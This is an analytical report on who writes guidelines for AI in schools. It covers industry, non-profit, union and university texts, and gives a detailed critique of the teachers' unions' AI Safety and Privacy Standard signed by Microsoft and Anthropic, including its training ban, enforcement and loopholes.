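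Other organisations helped to spread the TeachAI toolkit by recommending it. The California School Boards Association's *AI policy guide provides LEAs critical resources* offers it to districts as a starting point. The National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union and an adviser to TeachAI, does the same for its members in *AI in Education Partner Resources* (2025). Some state rules resemble the toolkit's. For example, TeachAI wants every pupil to have access to an AI tool that an assignment permits, and Ohio's model policy has a similar rule about tools that an assignment requires. The idea is simple, though, and Ohio's officials could have arrived at it independently.

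TeachAI gave organisations that represent school authorities a larger part in its second text, the April 2024 *Foundational Policy Ideas for AI in Education*. eSchool News names 14 organisations that led the work, including associations of superintendents and school boards and the National Education Association. More than 70 organisations informed it. The 14 have a stronger claim to speak for schools than the toolkit's ten authors, although Code.org and CoSN took part in both texts.

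### The software industry's own principles

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a US trade body, published seven principles for AI in education in the same month as TeachAI's toolkit. EdWeek Market Brief's *Ed-Tech Industry Group Calls for Equity, Data Privacy Safeguards in AI* reports that Pearson, D2L, Instructure, McGraw Hill and GoGuardian helped develop them. These companies sell textbooks, learning platforms and monitoring software. SIIA staff also reviewed guidance from the White House and other official bodies.

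All seven of the lobby group's principles apply to companies, but they are very easy to satisfy. Companies should protect student data and comply with state and federal law, which they are already legally required to do. They should also "strive for transparency" about their tools, but the principle sets no standard for how much they must disclose. Sara Kloek, an SIIA vice president, said that what the products do was "really opaque right now", so the association knew about the problem. If the principles had set a deadline for telling schools about new AI features, schools could have checked whether companies met it.

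Suzanne Bernstein of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called industry guidelines a good first step but said government still needed to regulate more. According to K-12 Dive, SIIA's president, Chris Mohr, said the principles would guide the development of these technologies. Companies could have used the principles to help them sell to careful school districts, but other companies would have been free to ignore them.

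### A British framework with named sponsors

Britain's Institute for Ethical AI in Education worked more slowly and consulted more people. Three people founded it in 2018: Sir Anthony Seldon, then head of the University of Buckingham; Priya Lakhani, whose company sells an AI learning platform; and Rose Luckin, the professor who later testified to MPs. The institute names its funders as McGraw Hill, Microsoft, Pearson, the private school group Nord Anglia Education and a charitable foundation.

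The Institute for Ethical AI in Education's *Developing a Shared Vision of Ethical AI in Education* (2020) argued that a framework would lack legitimacy unless it reflected the views of the people AI would affect. The institute interviewed experts from March to July 2020, when few schools thought they needed a policy on AI. It then made a serious attempt to hear from pupils, holding three of its eight roundtables for young people. More than 200 people attended an online summit that November.

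In March 2021, the Institute for Ethical AI in Education published the result, *The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, which has 33 criteria for schools that buy or use AI. Thirteen are demands the school should make of its supplier, and the other 20 are tasks for the school itself. A supplier should, for example, provide information to confirm that it did not design its product to be addictive or to keep pupils using it for longer than benefits their learning. It should also disclose where it made the system harder to explain in order to make it more accurate.

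The framework's weakness is that head teachers have no practical way to test what suppliers tell them. For most of these criteria, the school asks for "relevant information" and decides whether it is satisfied. The institute expected schools to stop buying from companies that could not answer, and it urged all suppliers to meet the requirements by September 2021. But it had closed by then, as its founders had planned, so it could not find out whether any supplier had complied. Nor could it revise the framework when ChatGPT arrived 20 months after publication. The University of Hong Kong's *AI Ethics Frameworks for Schools* still lists the framework as a resource.

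The sponsors had some visible influence. Sharon Hague, a senior executive at Pearson, sat on the advisory group, and her article *Finding togetherness through tech* (2021) appeared with the framework. In it she wrote that people see technology making learning "easier and more engaging". Because the institute named its funders, critics can consider such statements alongside the funding. Pearson and McGraw Hill also helped with SIIA's principles and advise TeachAI, so a school that consults all three texts is relying partly on the same two companies each time.

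### Google's workshops

Google helps education leaders write their own AI policies instead of supplying one. *From policy to practice* (Chase and O'Donnell, 2026) describes the company's "AI Policy & Guidance Labs" in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Spain and Sweden. Education leaders met policy experts and left with a formal position statement and a 12-month implementation plan. Google worked with outside experts to make the sessions "product-agnostic", meaning the plans could apply to any company's generative AI.

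A policy can encourage schools to buy AI products without favouring a particular one. A 12-month implementation plan would have been of little use to an education leader who wanted to spend the year without AI. Google already supplies much of the software schools use, so it can expect a good share of any general increase in demand. Chase and O'Donnell link to Google's own training courses and educator groups, and the company plans to turn the workshops into an "out-of-the-box" model for school systems anywhere.

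On the other hand, the workshops gave officials time together, which participants valued more than another framework. Google's account also says that teachers should decide when to use AI and should teach pupils when not to use it. A ministry could run similar workshops itself, without a sponsor, and allow for a decision to wait.

### Authors who run the institutions, and authors who keep vendors out

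The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive British universities, published five principles on generative AI in July 2023, backed by the universities' vice-chancellors. The universities committed to making students and staff AI-literate, equipping staff to support students, adapting teaching and assessment, upholding academic integrity, and sharing what they learned. They had already reviewed their rules on academic conduct.

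The universities that wrote these principles could apply them in their own institutions, as Australia's education ministers could with theirs. If a department does nothing, its students know which university promised to act. The drawback is that the universities chose commitments they would have to keep themselves, and all five are broad enough to make failure hard to prove. Lecturers have to redesign the exams, but the principles don't specify how much time they will get to do it.

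The *Student-First AI Policy*, published in November 2026, is a model policy for US school districts. Reports usually connect it with the Parabola Center for Law and Policy, but the center's page for the policy also names the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Critical Internet Studies Institute as authors. The three groups consulted the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, two Massachusetts teachers' unions and several groups that campaign against screens in schools. They list no technology company as an author or as an organisation consulted. The two unions belong to the national unions that advise TeachAI, so organised teachers had some part in both this policy and TeachAI's text.

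The policy requires independent evidence that an AI product meets standards for safety, privacy and effectiveness before students use it. It follows Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), which would suspend students' use of generative AI for five years, with two exceptions. The moratorium is intended as time to think, with the vetting policy to follow.

These organisations chose their allies as carefully as a vendor would. A parent whose disabled child relies on an AI reading aid might have wanted faster approval, and might have found little support for it among them. Still, the organisations do not profit if schools buy less AI, unlike companies that profit if schools buy more.

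### Do voluntary texts favour their sponsors?

The comparison only partly supports the charge that sponsors shaped these texts to suit themselves. If they had, we would expect the texts to place heavy demands on schools and few on vendors.

| Text | Demands on schools | Demands on vendors | Proof required from vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeachAI toolkit | Review policies, train staff, consult families, evaluate AI | Few, mostly through district contracts | Left to the district |
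| SIIA principles | None | Protect data, be transparent, work with schools | None |
| Institute for Ethical AI in Education | 20 of 33 criteria | 13 of 33 criteria | Mostly information from the supplier |
| Google's workshops | Position statement and 12-month plan | None mentioned in Google's account | None |
| Russell Group principles | Train people, adapt assessment, uphold integrity | None | None |
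| Student-First AI Policy | Vet AI products before students use them | Meet standards for safety, privacy and effectiveness | Independent evidence |

The Russell Group's universities do not sell AI to schools, yet their principles include no requirements for vendors. So a lack of such requirements is poor evidence of a sponsor's influence. People who write for teachers or lecturers may concentrate on what those readers can do. The industry association had every reason to spare vendors, but it addressed all of its principles to them.

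The last column shows that the texts with company backing rely on what vendors disclose about themselves, or let each district decide what to accept. Companies might well prefer this, though non-profits could also have chosen it because independent tests are expensive. ExcelinEd, which advises TeachAI, was more exact in *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026). It drafted the text as a state law and defined an "algorithmic impact assessment" that documents a system's data sources, accuracy and bias testing, among other things.

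Requiring independent evidence would be very demanding at present. Apfel reports in *Study* that in a review by EdReports, a non-profit that assesses teaching materials, only one of ten vendors offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved learning. A district that adopted the *Student-First AI Policy* in full might therefore approve almost nothing, and critics could reasonably call the policy a moratorium in effect. One possible answer is that vendors are free to pay for trials. Large companies can afford trials more easily than small ones, however, so the rule might also protect the companies that the *Student-First AI Policy* most distrusts.

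A district could soften the policy by requiring independent evidence only on safety and privacy at first, because these are much quicker to audit than effects on learning. It could then approve products for limited trials while evidence on learning accumulates.

None of these texts binds vendors, but the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a contract that companies sign, and all of its requirements are mandatory.

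### Common Sense Media as partner and assessor

Schools that cannot test AI products themselves need outside reviews. Common Sense Media, a non-profit familiar to many US families, reviews films, games and apps for parents, and began publishing ratings of AI products in late 2023. It initially rated tools made for education, including Khan Academy's tutor, higher than general-purpose chatbots and image generators.

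In January 2024 Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a partnership to write AI guidelines and educational materials for parents, teachers and young people. They also planned to select family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's online store, using Common Sense Media's ratings and standards. In November 2024 they released a free course for schoolteachers introducing AI and ChatGPT.

OpenAI brought knowledge of how its models worked, and Common Sense Media brought two decades of experience in explaining technology to parents. But the partnership also made Common Sense Media a judge of its partner's products. The conflict of interest was greatest in the store, where a good rating could bring users to OpenAI. Common Sense Media also helped to make the course, so it cannot give teachers an independent view of whether the course is balanced.

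Both sides of the argument over AI in schools still use Common Sense Media's ratings. TeachAI's toolkit recommends them to districts. The *Student-First AI Policy*, which calls for much stricter rules, cites the finding that Google's AI search features pose an "unacceptable risk". This suggests that the ratings are not simply advertising, although a harsh rating for Google is weak evidence that Common Sense Media is independent of OpenAI, Google's competitor.

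A better test is how Common Sense Media treats OpenAI itself. In November 2025 it and Stanford researchers concluded that ChatGPT and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Meta were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The partnership did not prevent public criticism, though it is easier to criticise a partner alongside three other companies than alone. Two months later OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had already worked together on lessons for teachers, merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's safety with AI.

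One body can both partner with companies and assess their products if it keeps the two roles clearly separate. It would need to publish any payments from the companies it rates, let outsiders repeat its tests, and have someone else review the materials it co-wrote. A school should treat such a body's rating as one opinion, and look for a second if the product comes from one of the body's partners.

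Common Sense Media has also had links to the drafting of official guidance. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* credits Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI safety, with expertise in youth protection, guidance for families and public policy. Reed was previously a deputy chief of staff in the Biden White House, so his contribution may draw as much on his experience in government as on his work in media.

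### What news organisations have done

News organisations have rarely co-written guidelines for AI in schools. None co-wrote the texts compared above, and TeachAI's long list of advisory organisations includes textbook publishers but no newspaper or broadcaster. The British institute came closest, with an advisory council of more than thirty members that included Ann Mroz, then editor of the teachers' magazine *Tes*, and Peter Horrocks, a former director of the BBC World Service. Their employers did not sign the framework.

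Newsrooms have good reasons not to help write the rules. They have to report on them afterwards, and many have a financial stake in AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in December 2023, while the Associated Press and News Corp have sold OpenAI access to their content. A publisher that helped to write a school's copyright rules could have an interest in favouring AI companies or in restricting them.

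Media organisations contribute more as educators. The News Literacy Project, a US non-profit founded by a former newspaper reporter, gives schools free lessons on checking sources and recognising false images. The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, published a template AI policy for newsrooms in 2024. A teacher who runs a student newspaper could adapt its approach to labelling AI-generated material more easily than a general principle about integrity.

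Public broadcasters have also tested the products. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked around 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. Newer models have replaced those versions, so a school should not rely on the figure. Broadcasters also gain if audiences distrust AI summaries of the news. The method is still useful, because a district could ask its history teachers to question a chatbot on their own syllabus and grade the answers before buying it.

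Reporting is the most common contribution, and it draws attention to people whom official processes leave out. In *Adults have struggled to set rules for AI in school*, Turner (2026) reported for the US public radio network NPR on a meeting of about 100 teenagers hosted by the Edward M. Kennedy Institute in Boston, which teaches how the US Senate works. The teenagers debated whether students should be allowed to use AI on assignments and tests, and then voted as senators. Few official processes have given students a vote, though this vote was not binding on any school.

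Journalists have also publicised policies that no authority has adopted. On 30 November 2026 the Boston public broadcaster GBH interviewed the Parabola Center's director, Shaleen Title, for ten minutes (Wintersmith and Rath, 2026, *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*). An interview like this can bring a model policy to parents who would never search for one, but it helps them less in judging the policy unless a vendor or a sceptical teacher also speaks.

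Other reporters compare promises with practice. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year*, found that students and teachers returning to school were unlikely to have clear and consistent rules, after organisations had spent three years publishing guidance for them. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, reported both Microsoft's commitments and the objections of observers who wanted more, including a Brooklyn mother who had campaigned for a moratorium.

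Keierleber's article and the report on missing evidence from vendors both appeared in EdSurge, an education news site owned by ISTE, one of the five organisations that lead TeachAI. This is a reason to read its coverage of TeachAI with caution, but EdSurge still reported that nine out of ten vendors had no outside evidence that their AI features worked.

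## How have teachers' unions turned guidelines into contracts with AI companies?

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest US teachers' union, asked AI companies to sign a contract because it wanted promises they could not simply ignore. Microsoft signed in September 2026 and Anthropic in November. Their promises are more specific than those in most voluntary texts, but under the contract's wording, a school district can enforce them only after adding them to its own agreement with the company.

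### From partnership to bargaining

The AFT worked with technology companies for several years before it bargained with them. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a post on a campus labour blog, counts at least half a dozen such partnerships since 2022 and reports that the union advertised free trials of the companies' software to its members. In 2024 the AFT published nine principles for using technology in schools, which no company had to follow.

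In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), founded the National Academy for AI Instruction with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The academy has teachers train other teachers to use AI, and aims to reach 400,000 teachers by 2030. The companies committed $23 million over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million in money and technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, told Education Week that this commitment was more meaningful than the companies' White House pledge because it came with a clear dollar amount.

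The union then began to ask for limits. In a speech in May 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, called for bans on screens from kindergarten to second grade, student-facing AI in elementary schools, and companion chatbots for children under 16. According to the AFT, she also promoted an enforceable standard for data privacy in the speech.

Events that summer showed why a company's promise to follow a union's guidelines might not be enough. In July, Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its chatbot for US schoolteachers, and promised to align its terms with the standards that the AFT was developing. According to Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, the company clarified in August that teachers who uploaded students' work might still violate the student records law FERPA unless their district had approved it. By then, teachers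 who had read only the July announcement could already have uploaded students' work.

Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the AI Safety and Privacy Standard on 7 September, after what the union called months of intense negotiations. They announced it two days later, a week after New York City declared its moratorium. Modan (2026) reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November.

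OpenAI apparently has not signed the Standard. In September Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed willingness and that she hoped they would sign soon, but on 2 December Keierleber named only Microsoft and Anthropic as companies that had adopted it. OpenAI's absence leaves a large gap because it is the academy's second-largest funder and, according to Education Week (2026), launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025. Google, the leading supplier of technology to US schools, is not among the adopters either.

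### What the companies promise

The version that Microsoft signed with the National Academy for AI Instruction is 31 pages long. It has ten principles, and a company has to accept all of them.

| Principle | Main promise |
|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | The company does not use data from students or educators to train AI models, except for safety |
| 2. Data minimisation | It collects only what the product needs |
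| 3. Data ownership | Schools and students own their data, and the company never sells it or uses it for advertising |
| 4. Human oversight | People can review what the AI decides, and the product does not simulate friendship |
| 5. Accountability | The company holds security certificates and reports data breaches within 72 hours |
| 6. Security | It protects data and pays outsiders to test its defences every year |
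| 7. Transparency for families | It publishes plain-language guides to its products |
| 8. Equity and accessibility | It builds in aids such as captions and funds an independent study |
| 9. No feature creep or lock-in | Schools get notice of major new features, can turn them off, and can take their data elsewhere |
| 10. Long-term responsibility | The bans on training with data and selling it outlast the contract |

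The training ban is the strictest of these. It covers prompts, uploaded files and the AI's answers, even if the company has removed names from them, and it applies to data collected before the company signed. The exception is for safety and security. For example, if a pupil tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, the company may analyse her message to detect the danger and use it to improve the software that flags such messages, but not to improve the chatbot in general. The company has to prove that each use qualifies. If the academy asks, a senior officer must also confirm in writing every year that no other training took place.

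The protection against tracking is weaker than the AFT suggested when it announced that students could never be tracked. The second principle prohibits keystroke logging, facial recognition, continuous location monitoring and long-term profiling, but a district can approve any of them in writing. The principle therefore does little for parents who worry mainly about what the school itself might do with the software. Microsoft also obtained an exemption for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help pupils practise public speaking. This exemption is reasonable because a program has to listen to speakers to coach them.

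The fourth principle also requires little human oversight. A product may not make decisions for teachers or students without "allowing for" human review, so the school can still choose not to review them. The Standard lists some uses as prohibited, including automated grading without review and automated decisions about discipline. The academy promises to teach educators that they must not use AI in these ways, but the company does not promise to prevent it.

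The ban on companion-style features has more substance. Companies may not offer features designed to foster emotional attachment, simulate friendship, or keep students engaged for longer than the learning task requires. Britain's Institute for Ethical AI in Education wanted schools to ask suppliers for information about the last of these, whereas here the company must promise not to do it. A breach would be hard to prove, however, because it depends on what the designers intended, and a lonely pupil can become attached to a maths tutor that wasn't designed to encourage attachment.

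The ninth principle covers features that companies add later, such as the Adobe image generator in Los Angeles. A company bound by the Standard would have to give notice before activating such a feature and let the district turn it off. But the company may post the notice on a website, so someone in the district has to check for it. The academy's checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but none of the ten principles sets that period.

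### Audits, breaches and the independent study

The Standard mostly uses "audits" to mean certificates from outside assessors. A company must hold, or be working towards, certificates for its management of security, privacy and AI. Microsoft does not yet have the AI certificate, ISO 42001, for its education products, and expects to get it by the end of 2027, about eight months before the two-year agreement expires. These certificates would reassure a district about how carefully a company handles its data, but would not show how a chatbot responds to a distressed 12-year-old. Checking such responses would be closer to the behavioural testing that the EDDS Institute wanted.

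The security tests are more concrete. Outsiders must attempt a break-in at least once a year, and the company must fix the most serious weaknesses within 30 days of finding them. The company must also tell the affected district about a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, even if it is still investigating.

The drafters were less careful about breaches after a contract ends, where two of the principles conflict. The ninth requires companies to report breaches for as long as they hold the district's data. The tenth ends that duty after two years, or once the company no longer holds any data, whichever comes first. If thieves stole old records in the third year, the company could cite the tenth principle to defend not reporting the theft, even though the ninth would require it to. The academy could easily fix this in the next version.

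The most unusual term is the equity study, for which the company has to fund peer-reviewed research within twelve months into how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students. The academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. The company may offer advice from its data scientists but may not edit, delay or suppress the findings.

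This is much better protection than most company-funded research has. But the Standard also prevents the company from using school data for benchmarking, so the researchers may have to rely on public datasets, separately authorised studies or artificial data. This restriction protects pupils' privacy but makes it harder to learn how a product works for the children who use it. Twelve months is also very little time to design a study, carry it out and get it through peer review.

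### Does a district have to ask?

The companies and the union have been inconsistent about whether districts must opt in to the protections. Smith said they would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing, according to Gioino (2026) in *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*. The agreement he had signed two days earlier requires compliance only for customers who have "opted in". According to Microsoft's fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard, districts "can add" the protections to their contracts. Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*, likewise reported that they would be available to all districts.

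Perhaps Smith meant that Microsoft would handle every district's data the same way. Even so, a district without the terms in its contract would find it much harder to sue Microsoft over them.

Anthropic's deal may go further than Microsoft's. *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which relies on the union's press release, reports that the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. The AFT (2026) says that this makes the terms enforceable in thousands of schools. But the copy that Anthropic signed with the National Academy for AI Instruction makes the protections available "upon request" to districts that opt in. Its wording on who is covered, its definitions and its two-year term are the same as in Microsoft's copy.

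Anthropic may have given districts more than it had to by changing its own terms. If it did, this is the most important difference between the two deals, because small districts without a lawyer would be protected even if they didn't know the Standard exists. The exemption for public-speaking software and the late certificate concern only Microsoft. A cautious district should ask either company to confirm in writing that the terms are part of its contract.

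### How enforcement works

A district that does have to ask would go through four steps:

1. It licenses an educational AI product from a company that has signed the Standard.
2. It asks the company for the protections. It can do this at any time, and Microsoft does not require it to renegotiate or renew its contract.
3. The company writes them into the district's licence or privacy agreement as a contract rider or in some other form. The wording can differ from the Standard's if the protection is at least as strong. The company has to "work diligently" on this, but has no deadline for finishing.
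4. The district chooses the settings. It decides which grades can use which products and how long the company keeps the data, and it obtains parents' consent for children under 13 where the law requires it.

The last step will probably take the most work. Microsoft describes itself as a processor that handles data on the district's instructions, so the district is responsible for consent. Once a district orders Microsoft to delete data, the company has up to 180 days to remove it from its active systems.

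If the company breaks the terms, the district can seek damages. It can also end the contract if the breach is serious and the company has failed to fix it. The Standard does not set an amount for damages, so a limit on liability in the district's existing contract would presumably still apply. Such limits can be very low, as OpenAI's $100 minimum for individual teachers shows. A district's lawyer should therefore check the existing contract for a limit, as well as reviewing the new terms.

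Only the academy can complain if a company fails to publish the guides for families, and only the academy and the AFT can complain if it fails to fund the equity study. The Standard expressly denies districts and other third parties any right to enforce either promise. The academy is also the one entitled to request the yearly statement on training and the security test results.

When the academy believes that a company has broken the Standard, it first has to discuss a remedy in good faith. The company then gets a "reasonable" period to fix the problem, which has no fixed maximum and depends on how complicated and risky the problem is. The academy cannot expel the company just because the repair is unfinished, as long as the company has started it and is pursuing it diligently. If the two sides disagree about whether there was a breach or how long the repair should take, senior representatives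 have to consult before the academy can go further.

In an emergency, the academy, the AFT or an affected district can act faster by asking a court for an immediate order to prevent continuing serious harm, such as prohibited training on pupils' data.

If discussions fail, the academy or the AFT can revoke the company's participation. The company must then stop advertising that it meets the Standard and announce its removal on its website. The academy may explain its decision publicly, but normally has to give the company five business days to comment first. Revocation carries no fine, and the company can keep selling to schools. Promises that a district has already added to its contract with the company remain in force.

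A company can also leave voluntarily with 60 days' notice. The ban on training with data already collected would continue, but the company would not have to offer the Standard to new customers. The threat of revocation will therefore work only if companies value the academy's approval. Two signatures suggest that they do at present, while parents and school boards are considering bans. It's less clear what a company would do if enforcement became expensive.

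Few of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States showed early interest in the terms. On 2 December Keierleber reported that about two dozen had expressed interest in adding them to their Microsoft contracts, according to Justin Spelhaug, who oversees the company's work with schools. Expressing interest did not commit a district to signing. But the terms had been available for only a month, and school contracts move slowly.

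### Which products count

The Standard applies only to "AI Provider Educational Products". A product qualifies if it uses generative AI, the company designed and marketed it primarily for students, teachers or administrators, and people log in to it under an agreement between the company and an educational body. The definition excludes general-purpose software, such as office, communication and search tools, even if a school pays for it.

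Claude for Teachers seems to qualify easily under the Standard when a district has signed up for it. Anthropic made it for teachers, and *Claude for Teachers, now available for schools and districts* offers it to them free as an institutional product. Anthropic's terms for schools already prohibit training on what customers type in and receive. But Anthropic first offered the product to individual teachers, who only had to verify that they worked in a US school. A teacher who opened an account in July without involving her district may have no agreement "between the educational entity and the AI Provider". She could fall outside the Standard while a colleague in the next district, using the same software, is covered. If she uses an ordinary Claude account, she is clearly outside it.

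Suppose a pupil improves a history essay with Copilot, an AI assistant in his word processor that Microsoft sells to offices as well as schools. If the district has licensed the general version, the definition excludes it, because Microsoft didn't design it primarily for education. A version made for schools would probably qualify. The two might look almost the same to the pupil, and he would have no reason to know which one had received his essay.

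The exclusion is understandable from the company's side, since Microsoft could hardly redesign all its office software to suit the academy. But pupils often use general products for schoolwork, and the definition gives companies a reason to sell schools those products instead of educational ones. The exclusion would also limit what Google's signature could achieve, because search is one of the excluded products. In December, 39 Democrats in Congress asked regulators to investigate Google for telling districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features.

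A district can close part of this gap by listing in its own contract every product the protections cover. The company doesn't have to agree to the longer list, but its response would show which products it considers educational.

### Usage data that can still improve products

The Standard has a separate category for "telemetry", which is technical data about how people use a product, with anything that could reasonably identify them removed. Companies may use telemetry to fix faults and "make product improvements", but not for advertising, profiling or training generative models.

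Sparks points out that removing names does not guarantee anonymity. In her example, a teacher uploads notes on a reading programme for pupils with dyslexia, a pupil writes an essay about a family quarrel on holiday in Maine, and a second teacher asks for a letter to support a child whose parents are divorcing after such a holiday. An AI system could connect the three and identify the child.

The example is a good warning about anonymised text, but it fits the telemetry rule less well. Essays and prompts are not technical data, and the first principle bans training on them even after the company has removed the names. But the same principle also contains a brief, confusing line stating that de-identified data "may be used for Telemetry Data". A company could read this as permission to turn anonymised essays into telemetry. The union could reply that this reading would defeat the rule, and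 that the agreement's guiding principle is to protect the student when in doubt. The union has the better argument, but the drafters should have settled the question in the text.

Another, smaller gap is that the telemetry rule forbids training "generative" models but does not mention other kinds, such as a program that predicts which exercise a pupil will find difficult. The ban on profiling would rule out some of these, but perhaps not all.

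### The companies' money and the parents' absence

Critics can reasonably ask how firmly the academy will act against companies that fund it. Microsoft provides more than half of the $23 million, so expelling it would mean punishing the academy's largest funder partway through a five-year programme. Companies that sign also agree to defend the academy and the AFT against claims by districts or users over the companies' products, and to pay any resulting damages. This is a sensible precaution for a union that endorses software it did not make, but it gives the union another financial tie to the companies.

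The union can point out that it has already acted against its funders' interests. Weingarten's proposed ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools would shrink the market for all three companies. The AFT can revoke a company's participation without waiting for the academy, and districts can enforce their own contracts without either of them. These points are reassuring about disputes between a district and a vendor, but less so about the promises that only the academy and the AFT can enforce. The next version could give an independent body, such as a university law clinic, the right to enforce those promises too, with few drawbacks.

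Parents took no part in the negotiations and are not parties to the agreement. The seventh principle gives them information, but they cannot enforce it themselves. Microsoft published a guide for schools and families on 2 December, four days before the Standard's deadline, after which the academy could have complained. Parents can ask the company questions directly in some cases, but they have to go through the district when the company acts only as a processor.

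A union might reply that parents elect the school board, which can demand the terms and sue over them, but this works only where the board is interested. Kelly Clancy, the Brooklyn mother who campaigned for a moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did not address the effects of AI on pupils' learning and well-being. Her criticism unfairly undervalues the training ban, which gives her children a protection that many schools could not have negotiated alone. But a parent involved in the negotiations might have asked for a right to refuse the software, which the Standard does not provide beyond any consent the law already requires.

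### Safe data and useful lessons

Fairplay, which proposed the five-year moratorium, praised the unions for acting but criticised the deal they obtained. In Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, objects that the deal avoids the question of whether schools should use student-facing AI at all. He also says there is no evidence that AI products teach children effectively. This slightly overstates the case, since one of the ten vendors in the EdReports review had outside evidence of better learning. But a company can comply with all ten principles and still sell a product that teaches nothing. Even the equity study only has to compare how products perform for different groups, so a product that failed every group equally could still meet that requirement.

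The AFT says it pursues the two questions separately, asking school authorities for bans and companies for privacy. This division makes sense because a company is unlikely to sign a contract declaring its own product unsuitable for young children. Weingarten called the agreement a first step and wants its safeguards in law. Golin sees a risk that schools will take the academy's seal to mean that a product is safe and effective. The academy makes this mistake more likely by calling the Standard "a seal of excellence". A plainer label, such as "privacy terms agreed", would be less likely to mislead principals.

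Golin also complains that schools have to execute and enforce the contract, which they are in no position to do. He would prefer laws that state attorneys general and individuals could enforce. Weingarten largely agrees that laws are needed, so the two differ mostly on what to do until legislators act. A district that is going to buy AI this year is better off with the Standard, but other districts could end up worse off if legislators conclude that the contract has solved the problem.

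### Bargaining with the employer

The Standard is an unusual contract for a union because the employer is not a party to it. In ordinary collective bargaining, a union negotiates pay and working conditions with the school district, and vendors are not involved. If the district breaks the agreement, a teacher can file a grievance, and an arbitrator may order the district to remedy the violation.

The two kinds of contract cover different problems. If a district wants to use AI to analyse lesson recordings and rate its teachers, the Standard gives teachers little protection, because it imposes no duties on districts and the district can approve the monitoring in writing. A collective agreement could forbid the practice, or require a human evaluator and let teachers see the data. But it cannot stop a vendor from training a model on the recordings, which only a contract with the vendor or a law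 can do.

The National Education Association (NEA) offers model contract language on AI for local unions to use in bargaining. The language takes effect only where a union and its district both agree to it. A local union can adapt it to its own schools, where its members are present to notice if the district ignores it. The AFT's approach can reach many more schools with a single agreement, but it depends on people in each district knowing about the terms.

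The law also limits bargaining. Some states restrict it severely, and North Carolina prohibits public employers from signing collective agreements, though a district there could still ask Microsoft for the AFT's terms. Even where bargaining is legal, employers often have to negotiate only over working conditions. A union can usually insist on discussing whether AI will evaluate teachers, but it may have a weaker claim to negotiate over whether ten-year-olds should use a chatbot, because a school board can treat that as education policy.

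The Massachusetts Teachers Association, the NEA's affiliate in that state, is campaigning to keep AI out of public schools. Privacy terms would not satisfy this political demand. A union that negotiates good terms may also make it easier for a school board to accept AI, which gives opponents a reason to refuse to negotiate. But if schools keep buying AI during the campaign, their teachers and pupils will need protection that a campaign cannot provide.

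Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, announced the Microsoft agreement alongside Weingarten and Smith, but he also supports New York City's moratorium. He told reporters that teachers trained in AI should examine the products before the city considers lifting the moratorium.

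## Why did New York City replace its AI guidance with a moratorium?

New York City Public Schools published guidance on AI in March 2026 and received about 6,500 comments on it. In September the city banned generative AI for students below high school. The consultation began only after officials had written a draft that assumed schools would use AI, and many of the parents who responded did not accept that assumption.

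### The traffic light

New York City Public Schools (2026) released the guidance on 24 March and invited comments until 8 May. The guidance sorted uses of AI by risk into red, yellow and green. Red uses, such as grading, counselling and writing special education plans, were banned. Green uses included brainstorming, scheduling and first drafts of messages that were not sensitive. Yellow uses required care. For example, a school could use AI to translate materials for pupils learning English, but a trained professional had to check the translation before it was used.

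Nearly all of these are things staff do. Students' own use of AI got little attention and a yellow light, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026), so individual teachers usually had to decide. Remapping Debate's *NYC DOE* (2026) noted that the sections on homework, academic integrity and "cognitive offloading" (letting a machine do one's thinking) were still "under development". Officials planned to publish them in a fuller "playbook" in June.

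Starting with staff made some sense, since many schools had been writing their own rules while they waited for the city's. But parents who wanted to know whether their children should be using chatbots at all would have had to wait another three months.

### Who wrote it

The district said it had developed the guidance in "close partnership" with an internal AI task force, a data privacy working group and an AI advisory council. Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools* gave a different account, as did a June letter from 29 of the 51 City Council members, reported in GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026).

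| Group | The district's account | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI task force | Helped to develop the guidance | Wrote it (Chalkbeat) |
| Data privacy working group | Helped to develop the guidance | Advised on earlier privacy policies, but not on the AI text (Chalkbeat's correction) |
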